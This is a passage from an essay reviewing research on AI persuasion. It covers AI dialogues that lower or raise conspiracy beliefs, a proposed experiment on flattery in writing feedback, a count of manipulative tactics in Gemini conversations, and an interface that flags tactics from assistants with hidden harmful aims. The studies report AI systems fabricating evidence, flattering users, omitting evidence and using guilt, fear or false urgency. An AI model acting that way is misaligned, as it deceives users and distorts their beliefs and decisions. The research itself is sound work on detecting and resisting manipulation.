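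The last option is to ask users again after a week or a month without the assistant. Opinions that depended on a passing mood, or on pressure in the conversation, should fade. This test is closest to the idea that manipulation works by temporarily disturbing someone's deliberation, and also resembles Christman's requirement that an attitude survive reflection under a variety of conditions. But how long an opinion lasts doesn't show whether it is well founded. People forget the details of good arguments and drift back to their old views, and they can keep a false belief for decades because nothing reminds them to question it.

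### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The clearest attempt to isolate evidence as the cause of a change of mind is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In this study, 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories each described a theory in their own words and gave the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a conversation. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

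That could have happened because people enjoyed the attention, deferred to a machine, or didn't realize that it was trying to change their minds. *Just the facts* tested explanations like these with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation. Telling people that the AI aimed to persuade them didn't remove the effect. Neither did asking them to debate it, keeping its replies short, or having it offer information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

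This experiment removes the arguments, and its result supports the rational explanation about as strongly as one could expect. Among the tactics the AI used, only those based on reasoning significantly accounted for the change in belief. In agreement with this, people who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach, though Nisbett and Wilson could object that they mentioned evidence simply because it was the most plausible explanation. A further experiment with 955 people, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, suggests that the effect doesn't depend on people thinking they are talking to a machine.

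Conversations like these can raise belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they lower it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans across four experiments. Each participant picked a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The ordinary GPT-4o had almost the same effects. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 percent during the conversation.

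People rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory, and said it gave them more new information. The largest changes showed some sign of an advantage for the truth. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. But on average the AI was about equally persuasive arguing for or against the theories, even though fact-checking classified 91 percent of them as false.

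The third experiment suggests that people do respond to what an AI presents as evidence. The researchers instructed the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, which cut the share of plainly false claims in its case for the theories from 22.8 percent to 5.9 percent. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction, while its case against the theories stayed about as effective as before. Much of its power to mislead came from making evidence up, although the instruction may also have made it sound more cautious, which would explain part of the drop.

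The remaining 4.6 points may partly reflect the few false claims that were left, but an AI can also build a case for a false theory by choosing true facts that point towards it. That would be version C again, which an instruction to be accurate doesn't rule out.

After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants were told in a second conversation that it had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. In the second, the participant who had reached 99 percent confidence ended at 10 percent. By contrast, when users of the biased writing assistants learned about the bias, their views didn't shift back. This may be because they learned only that the source was unreliable, which gave them nothing to replace the ideas they had already used, while the correction in the conspiracy experiments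 gave people evidence about the theory itself. But because that correction lowered belief below its starting level, it persuaded people as well as undoing the earlier influence.

It is unclear how far this applies to praise. A conspiracy theory is a claim about public events, and a warm reply without evidence gives a believer little reason to drop it. Someone who hopes she writes well may need much less to be convinced that she does.

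### An experiment on self-assessment

In the conspiracy experiments nearly every theory was false, so a fall in belief was nearly always a step towards the truth. In self-assessment, some users have improved and others haven't. Good evidence should push these two groups in opposite directions, so their average opinion might not move. The experiment therefore has to test whether each person's opinion follows her own writing.

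It could go like this for Dana and, say, 1,500 other people who use an assistant to write reports:

1. At the start and again after six months, everyone writes four short reports without the assistant. Editors who don't know the writers or the dates compare two early reports with two late ones, and their verdict is the objective measure. The researchers keep the other reports for the assistant to discuss, so that nobody can read the verdict off the conversation.
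2. Each person states how likely she thinks it is that the editors preferred her later reports.
3. The researchers assign people at random to different conversations with the assistant.
4. Everyone states the probability again. Half of them then see any evidence that the assistant left out and answer once more. The other half spend a week without the assistant before answering, so that the disclosure can't affect what time does by itself.

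The second step matters because it means people don't have to report what influenced them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* uses a similar approach. Participants judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed their answers on about 33 percent of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3 percent of those where it agreed. This difference shows the AI's influence without relying on participants' introspection, but it doesn't show whether they had good grounds to defer to the AI.

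The numbers in this table are invented. They show the average probability that people in each group give to having improved, after the conversation.

| Conversation | People who improved | People who didn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| All the drafts, plain tone | 75% | 30% | 45 points |
| All the drafts, warm tone | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Warm praise, no drafts | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
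| Favourable drafts only | 78% | 72% | 6 points |

The last column shows that only the full comparison makes people's opinions depend much on how they actually write. If half of the people in each group have improved, the average after the plain comparison is 52.5 percent, the same as after a chat about something else. A researcher who looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that the evidence had done nothing and that praise was powerful.

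In this example a warm tone adds five points for everyone, whether or not their writing has improved, but this does little harm compared with a difference of 45 points. The bottom row is the biggest problem for anyone who relies on people's own reports. These users could correctly say that the arguments convinced them, because the favourable drafts did change their opinions. Yet their opinions are almost no guide to whether their writing has improved. If they then saw the rest of their drafts, we would expect the difference to grow towards 45 points.

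The researchers should add a group that hears the assistant draw bad inferences from real drafts, and another that rereads the drafts without the assistant. If the second group does as well as the people who got the full comparison, the assistant's commentary added nothing beyond what people gained from rereading the drafts.

The editors' verdicts will contain errors, since good writers sometimes write badly, and these errors make the differences look smaller than they are. The results would also describe groups. Dana could learn from them that replies of a certain kind usually leave people with a more accurate view of their writing, which is useful higher-order evidence about her assistant. She still wouldn't know what happened in her own case, because she might be one of the few people who accept a good comparison only because of its tone.

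### Counting manipulative tactics

A developer who can't run an experiment like this might instead look at what the assistant says in conversations. The Google DeepMind evaluation by Akbulut and colleagues does this for Gemini 3 Pro's conversations about public policy, finance and health with people in Britain, the United States and India.

To measure the process, the researchers counted eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making someone doubt her surroundings, making her doubt her own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Another language model did the counting, but only in the policy conversations, because the team had not checked its accuracy elsewhere. To measure the effect, they recorded whether people's beliefs grew stronger or switched sides, and whether people acted, for example by signing a petition or putting part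 of their bonus into an investment. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

Some participants talked to a model explicitly instructed to use the tactics, and others to a model given only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. In the policy studies, the tactics appeared in 30.3 percent of replies with the explicit instructions and 8.8 percent without them. If the tactics were what moved people, the model told to use them should have been clearly more persuasive. Both models moved people more than the cards did on most of the policy measures, but the two did not differ significantly from each other. The explicit instructions made more difference to some beliefs in finance and health.

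The individual tactics weren't consistently linked to larger effects either. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis, and they are easy to misread. For example, the model might use guilt mainly when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

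Because agreement was poor, a count of tactics can't replace an experiment on what changed people's minds. The list also leaves out flattery and selective omission, which matter for self-assessment, so the empty praise in version B and the one-sided figures in version C could both score zero. The question in version D about what most good professionals do might count as pressure to conform. Dana would therefore learn very little from a low score about whether her assistant flatters her.

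### Showing users the tactics

If researchers can identify tactics, they can also show them to the user during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that does this. After the assistant's third reply, a notice warns the user that the assistant could be manipulative. After that, small tags mark replies that apply emotional, cognitive or social pressure. A user who opens a tagged reply sees the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it may be influencing her and the hidden aim it may serve.

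In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards that aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a 78 percent reduction. People with the interface also thought the advice was more biased and the assistant less ethical.

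This looks like good evidence for the hidden-influence reading, since most of the influence disappeared once people could see it. The result also contrasts with the failed warnings about writing assistants. Williams-Ceci had wondered whether a warning needs to appear alongside the biased text, and this interface puts it there. But the interface also identifies the tactic and its aim, and people may find it easier to resist someone talking to them than a phrase that completes their own sentence. Smith and colleagues tested all the features together, so we can't tell which helped.

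The users who moved less weren't necessarily reasoning better. They challenged the assistant's motives in fewer than one message in twenty, and about 40 percent of their messages showed no resistance at all. Their confidence in their opinions rose by about 11 points, the same as for people without the interface. They may have moved less because they weighed the advice more carefully, or because they discounted everything from a source with a warning on it.

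There is also a practical obstacle. The researchers had the assistant choose a tactic before each reply and passed that plan to the interface, which didn't detect tactics itself. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier agreed with them hardly better than chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. A commercial assistant won't usually supply such a plan, and an assistant that flatters because of its training may not have a plan.

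The experiment also did not include an honest assistant. A useful next step would be to put some of the same tags on sound advice and see how users respond. If Dana rejected an accurate comparison of her drafts because it was tagged "emotional pressure", the interface would have changed her mind without giving her any reason to think the comparison was wrong.
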